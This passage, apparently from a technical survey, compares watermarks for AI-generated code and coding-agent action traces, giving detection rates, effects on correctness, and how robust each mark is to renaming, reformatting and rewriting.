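They repeat this at several strengths, because a larger boost for green tokens makes the watermark easier to detect but breaks more programs.

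These benchmarks are a reasonable way to compare watermarks with each other, but they are very different from tracing code in real projects. The programs are tiny. In *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, Kim, Park and Han (2025) measured an average of 40 tokens for the human solutions in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. A real source file can be a hundred times longer, which would make detection easier. But a coding agent may change only a few lines of such a file, and the benchmarks contain no edits to existing code.

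The human comparison group is also small. On HumanEval, a 5% false positive rate means eight human solutions wrongly flagged, and 1% means one or two, so the experiment can't measure a rate as low as one in 1,000. Each problem has a single tidy solution, while code in working projects varies far more. These solutions have also been public for years, and the model may have seen them in training.

The tested models are small or old. Most of the early results come from StarCoder, a 2023 model with 15.5 billion parameters that solves a third of the problems in HumanEval. The 2026 tests use newer models with only 3 to 7 billion parameters. Researchers can add token-level watermarks only to models whose token scores they can change, which rules out most commercial models.

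### SWEET

SWEET, the watermark by Lee and colleagues, applies the green-list boost only where the entropy of the model's probabilities exceeds a threshold. The detector recomputes the entropy at every position, ignores tokens below the threshold and calculates the z-score from the rest.

A detector needs far fewer tokens if it ignores the forced ones. Suppose one token in twenty is an even choice between two candidates and the others are completely forced. With a boost of 2, a plain green-list detector needs about 44,000 tokens for an expected z-score of 4, because the forced tokens add noise but no signal. A detector that counts only the unforced tokens needs 110 of them, or about 2,200 tokens in total.

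Lee and colleagues tried several strengths of both watermarks on StarCoder and reported two settings for each. One gives the best detection with a drop in pass@1 of roughly a tenth, and the other gives the highest pass@1 with an AUROC of at least 0.9. DS-1000 is a set of 1,000 data-science problems. All detection rates are at a false positive rate below 5%.

| Tasks (pass@1 without a watermark) | Watermark | Small loss of correctness: pass@1 | Detected | AUROC of at least 0.9: pass@1 | Detected |
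|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (33.4%) | Green list | 29.6% | 40.2% | 25.3% | 65.2% |
| | SWEET | 32.6% | 83.5% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP (37.8%) | Green list | 34.5% | 17.8% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| | SWEET | 33.8% | 59.0% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| DS-1000 (26.3%) | Green list | 23.9% | 15.2% | 8.6% | 79.3% |
| | SWEET | 23.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 64.9% |

On DS-1000, the plain green list reaches good detection only by breaking two thirds of the programs that would otherwise have worked, while SWEET breaks a little over a quarter. These figures are best cases for both watermarks, because Lee and colleagues chose the settings using the same problems on which they report results.

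SWEET's threshold in these results was 1.2. If the paper uses natural logarithms, SWEET marks only tokens with higher entropy than an even choice among three candidates. Lee and colleagues found that raising the threshold brought pass@1 closer to that of the unmarked model. Detection improved at first, then got worse because too few marked tokens remained.

SWEET's lead was less consistent in other languages. At the settings with a small loss of correctness, it detected 81.7% of C++ programs, compared with 60.4% for the green list, but the green list did better on Java, detecting 51.8% of programs to SWEET's 45.7%.

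Longer programs were easier to detect. ClassEval has 100 tasks that each ask for a whole Python class, and the solutions average 352 tokens. SWEET detected 92% of the model's classes, and the green list detected 84%. The model was a version of StarCoder with extra training in following instructions, and it was more certain of its tokens than the original. Lee and colleagues therefore searched much lower thresholds, between 0.01 and 0.2, and tried boosts of up to 20, compared with a maximum of 4 before. Today's coding assistants are also trained to follow instructions, so settings that work for the original StarCoder may not suit them.

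### EWD

SWEET treats a token just above its entropy threshold the same as one with dozens of plausible alternatives. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed EWD, which replaces the threshold with weights that rise with each token's entropy. EWD changes only the detector, so the model still generates text with the ordinary green-list watermark.

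The detector gives each token a weight $W_i$, which in the main version is its spike entropy minus the lowest possible spike entropy. It then computes

$$z' = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{green}} W_i - \gamma \sum_i W_i}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\sum_i W_i^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is again the green share of the vocabulary. With a boost of 2 and half the vocabulary green, a forced token has a weight of zero, a 99/1 choice has a weight of 0.0067 and an even choice between two tokens has a weight of 0.157. The even choice therefore counts about 23 times as much as the 99/1 choice.

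Lu and colleagues ran three detectors on the same watermarked StarCoder programs, which they generated at a temperature of 0.7 with a boost of 2. Because the programs are identical, differences in the detection rate come from the detectors alone:

| Detector | HumanEval, 1% false positives | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green-list count | 33.1% | 41.4% | 11.5% | 34.8% |
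| SWEET's detector | 45.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| EWD | 46.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

EWD is clearly better on MBPP and slightly better on HumanEval, but at a false positive rate of 1% it still misses about half of the programs. In the same paper, all three detectors caught at least 98.5% of 200-token news articles at that rate, so the misses are due to the code rather than the green list itself.

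### STONE and other syntax-aware watermarks

Kim and colleagues object that high-entropy tokens aren't always safe to change. They measured entropy by token type with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, and found the highest average for keywords such as `if` and `for`. In their tests on HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests), 12.6% of the tokens that SWEET selected were part of the syntax, mostly delimiters and whitespace, even at SWEET's best setting. A wrong bracket or keyword can stop a program from running or change what it does.

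Their watermark, STONE, therefore leaves keywords, operators, delimiters, type names and whitespace unchanged. It boosts green tokens only among the remaining tokens, such as those in variable names and comments. The detector identifies syntax tokens from a fixed list, so it needs the key and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) but not the model or the prompt. This detector was 86% faster on average than those for SWEET and EWD.

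On HumanEval+, STONE scored 0.587 for correctness and 0.777 for AUROC, compared with 0.574 and 0.710 for SWEET. On MBPP+, STONE scored 0.571 and 0.982, compared with 0.502 and 0.867 for SWEET. STONE was also ahead in C++ and Java. The main results compare STONE with other watermarks but not with unmarked code, so they don't show how many programs it breaks.

The AUROC of 0.982 looks too high for the watermark alone. If the model's programs were as short as the human solutions, about 40 tokens, and every token were an even choice between two candidates, the boost of 1 that Kim and colleagues used would give an expected z-score of about 1.5 and an AUROC of about 0.85. Real code offers such a choice at far fewer tokens, which would lower both values. The model's programs were probably much longer than the human ones, or some other difference between the two groups helped the detector.

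In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) avoided this problem by comparing watermarked programs with unmarked programs from the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. Before testing STONE, they corrected three errors in its released code, one of which gave every position the same green list. At a boost of 0.5, which Kim and colleagues had used for HumanEval+, STONE's AUROC was only about 0.64. At a boost of 2, it was 0.869, and its detector identified 42.8% of the watermarked programs at a false positive rate of 1% and 60.4% at 5%.

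The two tests differ in model, comparison group and software, so the drop from 0.777 to 0.64 has several possible causes. Choi and colleagues also removed the step that skips syntax tokens during generation, so their result applies to STONE's detector and doesn't show whether the original version keeps code correct.

Kim and colleagues also tested CodeIP, an earlier watermark that uses a trained grammar model to choose suitable tokens. Its AUROC was at least 0.945 on all four benchmarks, but at most 9.3% of the programs generated with it passed the tests, and none of the C++ programs did. A watermark can therefore score well on detection even when most of the code generated with it doesn't work.

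Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, treat syntax less strictly. Their watermark, GDW, uses a parser to find which tokens the grammar allows next and boosts only the green tokens among them. Names and literals get twice the boost of keywords and operators and count twice as much in detection. In their measurements, names and literals had higher entropy on average than syntax tokens. This is compatible with the high entropy that Kim and colleagues found for keywords, because the syntax group also contains brackets, operators and other predictable tokens.

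### A comparison on newer models

Yu and colleagues compared GDW with six other watermarks on four open models. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of watermarked programs the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. They varied each watermark's strength, recorded F1 and pass@1, and averaged F1 over the range of pass@1 that all the watermarks covered. A high average means detection stays good without much loss of correctness.

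The table shows the averages for Qwen3-4B, the most recent of the four models. Yu and colleagues state a false positive rate of 1%. They generated programs either by sampling at a temperature of 0.1 or by beam search, which keeps several partial programs at each step and finally returns the one with the best overall score.

| Watermark | HumanEval, sampling | HumanEval, beam search | MBPP+, sampling | MBPP+, beam search |
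|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.714 | 0.815 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| SWEET | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| EWD | 0.796 | 0.831 | 0.797 | 0.852 |
| STONE | 0.666 | 0.671 | 0.669 | 0.683 |
| CodeIP | 0.722 | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.796 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| GDW | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.875 |

GDW, the paper's own method, scores best in every column and in every other setting the paper reports. SWEET's advantage over the plain green list is much less certain than in the older tests. SWEET leads in only one of the four columns, and with beam search the green list beats it on both sets of problems.

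None of the scores is below 0.666. A detector that flags every program has an F1 of two thirds if half of the programs are watermarked, whereas a detector with no signal would have an F1 of about 0.02 at a false positive rate of 1%. The reported scores therefore most likely use the threshold that maximizes F1, not one fixed by the false positive rate. If so, two thirds is the minimum, and STONE's scores of 0.666 to 0.683 mean almost no detection.

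The averages also include settings that providers would be unlikely to use. For HumanEval with sampling, they cover pass@1 values from 23.2% to 53.7%, and at the lower end the watermark breaks more than half of the programs that would work at the upper end. A provider would probably accept only a small loss of correctness, and the average doesn't show which watermark is best within that limit.

### Detection without the prompt or the model

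The detectors for SWEET and EWD must recompute the entropy of each token. This requires the model and, for exact values, the prompt. Without the prompt, a detector may assign high entropy to a variable name that the model copied from the prompt, and so count a token that the watermark did not influence.

Lu and colleagues point out that the prompt is sometimes available, for example when a teacher has set the assignment. A coding agent's prompt is much harder to reconstruct because it can include earlier messages, project files and the output of every command the agent has run.

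Lee and colleagues replaced the real prompt with generic ones, such as the bare function header `def solution(*args):`. They ran the SWEET detector with five of these and averaged the z-scores. Detection was worse than with the real prompt but better than with the plain green list.

Lu and colleagues found that on MBPP, at a false positive rate of 5%, using a generic prompt reduced the F1 score from 0.830 to 0.600 for EWD and from 0.765 to 0.580 for SWEET's detector. If the test had equal numbers of watermarked and unwatermarked samples, these scores imply that the detection rate fell from 74% to 45% for EWD and from 65% to 43% for SWEET. The plain green-list count, which doesn't use the prompt, stayed at 35%, so EWD lost about three quarters of its lead over it.

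Needing the model to check code is a separate difficulty, because a provider may not want to give a commercial model to everyone who checks code, and running a large model on every file is expensive. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the model with a much smaller predictor. Their software converts the preceding tokens back into text, and a small language model turns the last part of that text into a list of numbers. A simple neural network then predicts whether the next token's entropy is above or below a threshold, rather than its exact value, which turned out to be hard to learn.

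The predictor has 130 million parameters in total, less than 1% of StarCoder's 15.5 billion. On HumanEval, it detected 78.7% of watermarked programs at a false positive rate below 5%, about the same as SWEET (78.9%) and EWD (78.0%) with the full model. Pass@1 was 29.4% with the watermark and 33.4% without it. When a StarCoder model with a billion parameters was used to estimate entropy instead, detection rates fell to 61.5% for SWEET and 74.5% for EWD.

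On MBPP, Invisible Entropy detected 53.4%, close to SWEET's 53.6% but well below EWD's 67.8%. Gu and colleagues trained the predictor on MBPP, so the HumanEval result is better evidence of how it handles new problems. The method doesn't need the original model, but it may still need the prompt, because the predictor works from the preceding text.

Invisible Entropy also chooses a separate threshold for each program. It tries thresholds from high to low and stops when a higher one would give more green tokens while marking a smaller share of the text. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect false positives, since the z-score of human code has the same distribution at any fixed threshold. But the search uses the green tokens to choose the threshold, so human code has several chances to get a high score by chance. The measured detection rates allow for this if the researchers ran the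 same search on the human solutions. A standard cut-off such as a z-score of 4 could still produce more false positives than the usual formula predicts.

Some newer watermarking methods use training to choose where to put the signal. Guo and Cheng (2025), in *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models*, use a program's syntax tree during training to identify parts that have acceptable substitutes. *Adaptive Code Watermarking Through Reinforcement Learning* describes CodeTracer, which trains a small companion model on feedback about correctness and detectability. Its detector needs neither the original prompt nor the full model. *SynMark* (2026) adapts the boost to the syntax and embeds a message that could identify a particular model or user.

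### SynthID-Text and temperature

SynthID-Text is Google DeepMind's watermark for language models. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and chooses between them using pseudorandom scores computed from a secret key, rather than a green list. If all the candidates are the same token, the key has no effect.

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, SynthID-Text performed poorly on code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, their largest model, it scored 0.687 on Python, 0.705 on Java and 0.701 on Go. These scores are close to the apparent floor of two thirds, while the green list scored 0.797, 0.887 and 0.896. SynthID-Text's best score in any setting was 0.813, on Java programs written by the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

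The generation settings put SynthID-Text at a disadvantage. At a temperature of 0.1, a 60/40 choice between two tokens becomes a 98/2 choice, so the candidates SynthID-Text picks from are nearly always identical. Beam search also favours the most probable continuations. The results show that SynthID-Text has little effect when a code model runs almost deterministically, but not how well it would work at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.

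Low temperatures weaken the green list less because the software normally adds the boost before it applies the temperature. With a boost of 2 and a temperature near zero, a green token can replace a red token that has a probability of up to 88% and that the model would otherwise have picked every time.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on EXP-EDIT, a distortion-free watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues. They ran StarCoder once at a temperature of 0.2, excluding the least likely tokens, and once at a temperature of 1, letting the model choose from its whole vocabulary. The false positive rate was below 5% throughout.

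| Tasks | pass@1 at 0.2 | pass@1 at 1 | Detected at 0.2 | Detected at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.6% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 42.7% |
| MBPP | 37.5% | 22.7% | 4.4% | 33.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.2% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 37.8% |
| C++ | 28.3% | 16.7% | 9.1% | 40.2% |
| Java | 32.1% | 14.3% | 2.4% | 51.2% |

At the low temperature, the detector flags watermarked programs hardly more often than human ones. At the high temperature, it flags a third to a half of the watermarked programs, but the model solves far fewer problems. The higher temperature caused that loss, since pass@1 on HumanEval fell by a similar amount without the watermark, from 33.4% to 18.3%.

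A higher temperature doesn't always help detection. On ClassEval, the detection rate for the instruction-trained StarCoder rose only from 2% to 4%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model's extremely concentrated probabilities, which leave few open choices even at a temperature of 1.

Temperature matters much less for watermarks that boost green tokens. When Lee and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on HumanEval, the AUROC values for SWEET and the green list stayed in about the same range.

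### Renamed variables and other edits

People often rename variables when they adapt generated code, and variable names make up a large share of the open tokens. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of renaming on 273 MBPP programs. When they renamed every variable, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8, which was still higher than that of the green list or EXP-EDIT.

Gu and colleagues renamed increasing shares of the variables in HumanEval programs. Invisible Entropy and EWD kept an AUROC of around 0.9, while SWEET fell below 0.8. They also report that the green list fell below 0.2. A weaker signal would not easily explain this, because a detector with no signal would score 0.5. In tests by Choi and colleagues, renaming eight variables per program only reduced the share of programs that STONE caught from 42.8% to 39.5%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

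Comments also carry part of the signal, and *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that SWEET and EWD detect far fewer programs without them. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that token-level code watermarks, including SynthID-Text, do not reliably survive when a program is rewritten.

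## Tests of watermarks placed in a program's structure and meaning

Token-level watermarks weaken when someone rewrites a text, because the new tokens were not chosen using the key. A semantic watermark uses choices that can survive rewording. In prose, it can use the choice of what the next sentence says, but the task fixes what a program does, so a semantic watermark in code has to use the program's form.

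### Marks in the meaning of sentences

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, designed a watermark for whole sentences of prose. It works as follows:

1. A small neural network converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Three random planes divide the space of embeddings into eight regions.
3. The region of the previous sentence seeds a random number generator, which declares two of the eight regions valid.
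4. The model drafts the next sentence again and again until a draft lands in a valid region or the software reaches a limit on attempts.

The software also rejects drafts that land close to a plane, because a slight rewording could push them across it. With a quarter of the regions valid, a sentence takes about four drafts on average, or more with this rule. The detector counts the sentences in valid regions. By chance, about one in 4,096 unmarked six-sentence texts would have every sentence in a valid region.

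Hou and colleagues compared SemStamp with the green list on 200-token texts by a small open model, before and after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Text | Green list, original | SemStamp, original | Green list, paraphrased | SemStamp, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 98.4% | 93.9% | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| Book summaries | 99.4% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 55.0% |
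| Reddit posts | 97.5% | 97.7% | 27.3% | 47.5% |

SemStamp survives paraphrasing better, but it still misses about half or more of the paraphrased texts. One weakness is that a random plane can separate two sentences with nearly the same meaning. *k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the planes with clusters of similar sentences from the relevant kind of text, which makes the watermark more robust.

The method requires a model that can give answers with different meanings, but correct answers to a coding task must all do the same thing. Suppose the model drafts the function `all_below` eight times. An encoder that captured only what a program does would put all the correct drafts in one region. That region would be invalid three times out of four, and only an incorrect function would land in a different one. An encoder that also captured the form of the code would separate the drafts, but then renaming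 a variable could move a program to another region. Comments are prose and could carry a sentence-level mark, but anyone can delete them without affecting the program.

### Counting the bits in equivalent programs

Code watermarks therefore keep the behaviour fixed and use the choice among equivalent forms. This function finds the pairs of numbers that add up to a target and counts its steps:

```python
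def pairs_with_sum(nums, target):
    found = []
    steps = 0
    for x in nums:
        for y in nums:
            steps = steps + 1
            if x < y and x + y == target:
                found.append((x, y))
    return found, steps
```

It contains five independent two-way choices:

- `[]` or `list()`
- `steps = steps + 1` or `steps += 1`
- `x < y` or `y > x`
- `x + y` or `y + x`
- the sum before or after `==`

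These choices give $2^5 = 32$ versions with the same results, so they can carry at most five bits. The bits come from the programming language, not from the model's uncertainty, so even if a model always wrote the version above, software could turn it into any of the other 31 afterwards. This is the main advantage of structural marks for low-entropy output.

Five bits can identify which of 32 models wrote a function, or they can hold one fixed pattern that shows the function is marked, but they can't do both. If each of the 32 patterns identified a model, every unmarked function would also appear to come from one of those models. With one fixed pattern, an unmarked function matches one time in 32, or 3.1%, provided its author made all five choices at random.

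A usable detector has to combine evidence from several functions. If every choice must match, the false positive rate is 1 in 1,024 with two functions, 1 in 32,768 with three and about 1 in a million with four. Two may be enough for a single disputed file, but a code host that scans millions of files would need at least four. A detector that tolerates edits needs more functions. With eight functions and 40 choices, it can accept up to five mismatches at a false positive rate of about 1 in 1.4 million.

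Programmers don't choose at random, however. Most Python programmers write `[]` and `steps += 1`, and Python's official style guide recommends lower-case variable names with underscores. Suppose each of the five choices has a usual form that programmers pick 90% of the time. A pattern of the five usual forms would match 59% of unmarked functions. A pattern of five unusual forms would match only 1 in 100,000, but it would look odd to a reader. A mark that kept the usual frequencies could carry only 0.47 bits per choice, or 2.3 bits for the whole function.

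This problem does not show up in the average false positive rate. Every function matches exactly one of the 32 patterns, so the average over all patterns is always 1 in 32, however uneven the choices are. Choi and colleagues measured the effect with a four-bit watermark. On unmarked code, the average rate was 1 in 16, but the rate for the worst of the 16 patterns was 27.6%. Reducing the false positive rate to about one in a million takes five independent items at 1 in 16, but eleven at 27.6%.

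Functions by the same person aren't independent either. If the pattern is the same everywhere and happens to fit the author's habits, a hundred functions are hardly better evidence than one. A secret key solves this by setting a different random pattern for each function. Each of the author's choices then has an even chance of matching, whatever their habits, because the key makes the pattern random. The drawback is that about half of the choices in marked code take the less usual form.

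### Marks made by rewriting finished code

*Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents SrcMarker, which writes four bits into each function in C, C++, Java or JavaScript. A neural network reads the function and the four bits, then picks a new name for a variable and a combination of rewrites, such as turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop. Fixed rules make these changes to the syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds from the code. To extract the mark, a second network reads the finished function and outputs four bits.

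SrcMarker's ten kinds of rewrite have 4,096 combinations, which in theory can encode 12 bits. But a function without a loop can't use the loop rewrites, and the average number of usable combinations was only 18 (4.2 bits) for one large set of Java functions and about 100 (6.6 bits) for a set in C. Variable names provide most of the signal. A version that used only names got 91% of the bits right, compared with 74% for one that used only rewrites. The new names don't always suit the code, as in one of the paper's examples, where a counter called `pos` becomes `circular`.

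SrcMarker recovered all four bits of the watermark in 75% to 95% of functions, depending on the dataset and the type of network. Guessing would recover all four in 6.25% of functions. More than 97% of the marked solutions to standard programming problems still passed their tests.

The extractor outputs four bits for any function, marked or not, so one function isn't enough to show that a mark exists. Yang and colleagues therefore split a longer identifier across a project's functions and accept the mark if the probability of matching that many bits by chance is below 1%. A project needs at least two functions to pass, because the probability of a chance match is 1 in 16 for four bits and 1 in 256 for eight. In a test on 213 unmarked projects, two (0.94%) passed.

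*Efficient and Universal Watermarking for LLM-Generated Code Detection* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes ACW (AI Code Watermarking), which marks code as AI-generated but doesn't identify the model. (Guo and Cheng's watermark has the same abbreviation but works on tokens during generation.) ACW has 46 rewriting rules. One hashes each operand in a sum and puts the operand with the larger hash first, so `a + b` may become `b + a`. Others remove an unnecessary `else` or correct the spacing.

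Every rule is idempotent, which means that applying it a second time changes nothing. The detector therefore applies the rules to a file and reports a mark only if the file does not change. If unmarked code satisfies each rule half the time, it satisfies six rules one time in 64, or 1.6%.

Li and colleagues tested ACW on Python programs written by GPT-4, GPT-4o and an open Qwen model. ACW detected 94.5% to 97.9% of the watermarked programs and wrongly flagged at most 0.17% of the human-written solutions. Watermarking lowered the share of tests passed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

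The false positive rate may be low partly because human code is untidy. Benchmark solutions often have irregular spacing, and the detector reports no mark if the code breaks even one spacing rule. In a project that formats every file automatically, human code would satisfy many of these rules too. The detector would then depend on the less predictable rules, such as operand order, and a short function might have only two or three places to apply them.

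Choi and colleagues developed a mark that carries a much larger payload, 24 bits, which is enough for a four-character model name such as "gpt4". The mark uses eight two-way choices in Python, including the five in the example above, and the naming style of variables. The four possible styles, `num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` and `NUM_VAL`, encode two bits. The software adds at least eight check bits for error correction and spreads all the bits across the file in an order that depends on a secret key. In larger files, several places carry the same bit, and the detector takes a majority vote.

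The mark needs room for at least 32 bits. The smallest files that qualified averaged 42 lines, so a single short function can't hold it. The detector recovered the name from all 1,750 marked files and found no mark in 1,750 unmarked ones. Zero false positives in 1,750 files shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 0.2%. The paper's figure of 1 in 17 million assumes that the choices in unmarked code are random.

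All the marked files still parsed as valid Python. This is weaker evidence than passing tests, because a valid program can still give wrong results. For example, changing `a + b` to `b + a` makes no difference for numbers but can change the result for strings.

### Marks made by instructions and cue words

A model can also be instructed to mark its code as it generates it. Fahad and colleagues tested this with PromptMark, which doesn't need access to the model's token probabilities and so works with commercial models. A secret key selects a list of letters, and the prompt tells the model to begin comments and identifiers, such as variable names, with these letters where possible. The software then runs the program's tests and checks the strength of the mark. If the program fails or the mark is too weak, the software gives the model feedback and asks it to try again. The model typically needs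 about two attempts.

The detector collects the first letters and calculates how likely it is that unmarked code would contain so many from the list. PromptMark encodes no information beyond the mark's presence, although a provider could give each of its models a different key.

The first letters of names are also unevenly distributed. The list is drawn from the 10 to 12 most common initials in human-written Python, which keeps the names natural, but these letters begin 52% to 62% of the identifiers in human code. So even if every name in a program fits the list, the detector needs 8 to 10 names to reach a false positive rate of 1%, and 22 to 29 for one in a million. These figures assume that names are independent, but a shop's software may have many related names that share a first letter, such as `customer`, `cart` and `checkout`. Fahad and colleagues recommend measuring how often the listed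 initials normally occur in the developer's own code.

The table shows detection at a false positive rate of 1%, and the share of programs that passed all their tests:

| Model and tasks | Detected | AUROC | Passed without the mark | Passed with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MBPP | 96.7% | 0.994 | 64.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HumanEval | 90.0% | 0.970 | 85.5% | 88.9% |
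| Claude Sonnet 4, MBPP | 87.0% | 0.987 | 64.0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 64.0% | 0.930 | 96.3% | 94.0% |

The higher pass rates don't show whether the watermark itself makes code more or less correct, because PromptMark could retry after failing tests and the unmarked runs could not. Retries don't explain the whole difference, since a simpler version without them passed 98% of the MBPP problems with Gemini. PromptMark's prompt also instructs the model to use the function name that the tests expect, and the unmarked runs may have lacked this instruction.

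Code Acrostic is a token-level watermark designed to survive the removal of comments. It favours green-list tokens only directly after cue words from a secret list. The cues are tokens that many different tokens can follow, identified by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text. The detector ignores all other positions and needs the cue list but not the model. Like the ordinary green list, it shows only that a mark is present.

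In *CODE ACROSTIC*, the watermark reached an AUROC of 0.772 on HumanEval with a small DeepSeek model, compared with 0.750 for EWD and 0.692 for SWEET. Pass@1 fell from 53.1% without a watermark to 51.2% with it, a difference of three problems. On the code alone, it detected 34.8% of the marked programs, while the other three methods detected between 16% and 21%. All methods used the same z-score threshold, but the paper doesn't report the false positive rate at that threshold.

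### What formatters and refactoring do to the marks

The table gives the measured effect of common changes. The measures differ, so the rows can't serve as a ranking.

| Watermark | Measure | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SrcMarker, Java | Bits read correctly (guessing gives 50%) | 97.3% | Half of the variables renamed | 79.9% |
| | | 97.3% | All variables renamed | 62.7% |
| | | 97.3% | Up to three random rewrites | 75.1% |
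| ACW, GPT-4 on MBPP | Accuracy | 99.0% | Automatic clean-up with 369 rules | 97.9% |
| 24-bit mark, files of about 42 lines | Names recovered | 100% | Four variables renamed | 98.4% |
| | | 100% | Eight variables renamed | 1.6% |
| 24-bit mark, files of about 94 lines | Names recovered | 100% | Eight variables renamed | 97.6% |
| PromptMark | AUROC | 0.983 | Comments removed | 0.946 |
| | | 0.983 | Paraphrased and renamed by a model | 0.714 |
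| Code Acrostic | Programs detected | 85.4% | Comments and explanations removed | 34.8% |

A formatter that changes only spacing and line breaks does little harm to most of these marks. It doesn't change names or the syntax tree, so the choices behind SrcMarker, PromptMark and the 24-bit mark stay the same. Choi and colleagues prove this for their own mark. ACW is more vulnerable because some of its rules concern layout, and a formatter with different conventions would break them. Code Acrostic computes its green lists from the preceding tokens, which can include spaces and line breaks, so a formatter can change the lists.

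Unlike formatters, linters look for questionable constructions and can often correct them automatically, for example by replacing `== None` with `is None`. Each correction restores the usual form and erases any bit the watermark stored in the choice between the two.

Renaming damages SrcMarker and PromptMark most, since names carry much of their signal. Pooling bits from many functions can make up for some of the loss. If SrcMarker reads 62.7% of the bits correctly after someone renames every variable, a project needs about 21 marked functions for an even chance of passing the 1% test, and about 88 for a threshold of one in a million. This calculation assumes that the bits read from unmarked code are independent coin tosses.

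The 24-bit mark is easier to recover from longer files because each bit gets more votes. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in code written by commercial models. After they renamed eight variables, the detector recovered the name from 58.8% of GPT-4.1's programs but only 24.4% of Llama 4's, which were about half as long. Refactoring can also remove one kind of choice throughout a file. When Choi and colleagues changed the order of operands everywhere, recovery fell to 41.6% in the smallest files and 81.6% in the largest.

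The evidence on ACW is contradictory. Li and colleagues found that accuracy stayed above 95% on every dataset after they cleaned up the marked code with Ruff, a Python linter. Choi and colleagues found that detection fell to 0% after any single kind of change, including renaming two variables. The results differ partly because the two groups tested different changes. Ruff favours many of the same tidy forms as ACW, while renaming a variable changes its hash, which can reverse the order of operands that ACW requires. ACW's detector also needs every rule to hold, which *MATRIX* (2026) criticises as a weakness.

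Even so, a rate of exactly 0% is hard to explain. In one group of files, comparisons with `None` occurred only 0.3 times per file on average, so at least 70% of the files had none. Changing these comparisons should have left those files unchanged, yet ACW failed on all of them. The test software may have regenerated each file from its syntax tree, which would have changed the layout everywhere. Choi and colleagues also used a different set of rules, 45 from a commercial refactoring tool. Their result shows ACW can be brittle, but it probably overstates how often the original would fail.

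A complete rewrite by a capable model removes structural marks almost entirely. Choi and colleagues had five models refactor 250 marked files each. The 24-bit name survived in none of GPT-4.1's versions and in at most 1.6% of those by each of three other strong models. It survived in 32.8% of the versions by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often left the code's names or structure unchanged.

They also prove a general limit. If the new program depends only on what the old one did, and not on how its author wrote it, then marked and unmarked versions of the old program lead to the same range of new ones, and no detector can find any trace of a mark in the new program's syntax. Real models see the old code and may copy parts of it, so the limit applies to them only approximately.

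### Marks in a coding agent's actions

A watermark can also be placed in the record of a coding agent's actions. Before an agent changes a program, it lists directories, searches for names and opens files, and it can often do these things in more than one way. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses these choices to carry the watermark and leaves the resulting code unmarked.

The mark is a six-bit label, which can distinguish 64 deployments of an agent. Suppose the agent is about to open `parser.py` for the first time:

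1. The secret key and the filename decide whether this action will carry a mark. About 30% of filenames qualify.
2. If it does, the key picks some of the label's six bits, for example the first, fourth and fifth, and the software computes whether their sum is odd or even.
3. The key decides whether to reverse the result, which then selects one of two similar commands for reading the file.

Each marked action gives the detector one equation about the label. Six independent equations are enough to solve for six bits, but the detector must also establish that a mark exists. To do this, it compares the equations with all 64 possible labels and accepts the best one only if its score is high enough, which takes at least ten filenames. The probability that all ten match a label claimed in advance by coincidence is 1 in 1,024. The reversal in the third step serves the same purpose as a changing pattern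 in code. Because of it, an agent that always prefers one command still matches only half the time by chance.

A single run often contains too few suitable filenames, so Zeng and colleagues pooled 50 runs at a time. They tested three agent programs with three language models and recovered the correct label in all 27 groups, although every group used the same label. Recovery was still at least 96.3% after they randomly inserted, deleted or replaced 20% of the recorded actions.

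A second layer of the watermark detects changes to the record. It inserts extra read-only actions, called seals, whose type depends on the key and on the actions before them. There are 12 types, so a changed passage has about a 1 in 12 chance of still fitting its seal. Further seals cover pairs of passages and the end of the run. The system detected 95.5% to 100% of single changes to protected parts of the record. When it could locate a change, it typically narrowed the location to a stretch of 15 actions, in runs that averaged 41 actions.

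The seals added about seven actions per run for SWE-agent, one of the three agents. With both layers, the agents solved 26.9% of the programming tasks, compared with 26.3% without a watermark. Of the nine combinations of agent and model, five did better with the watermark and four did worse, so there is no sign that it helps or harms performance.

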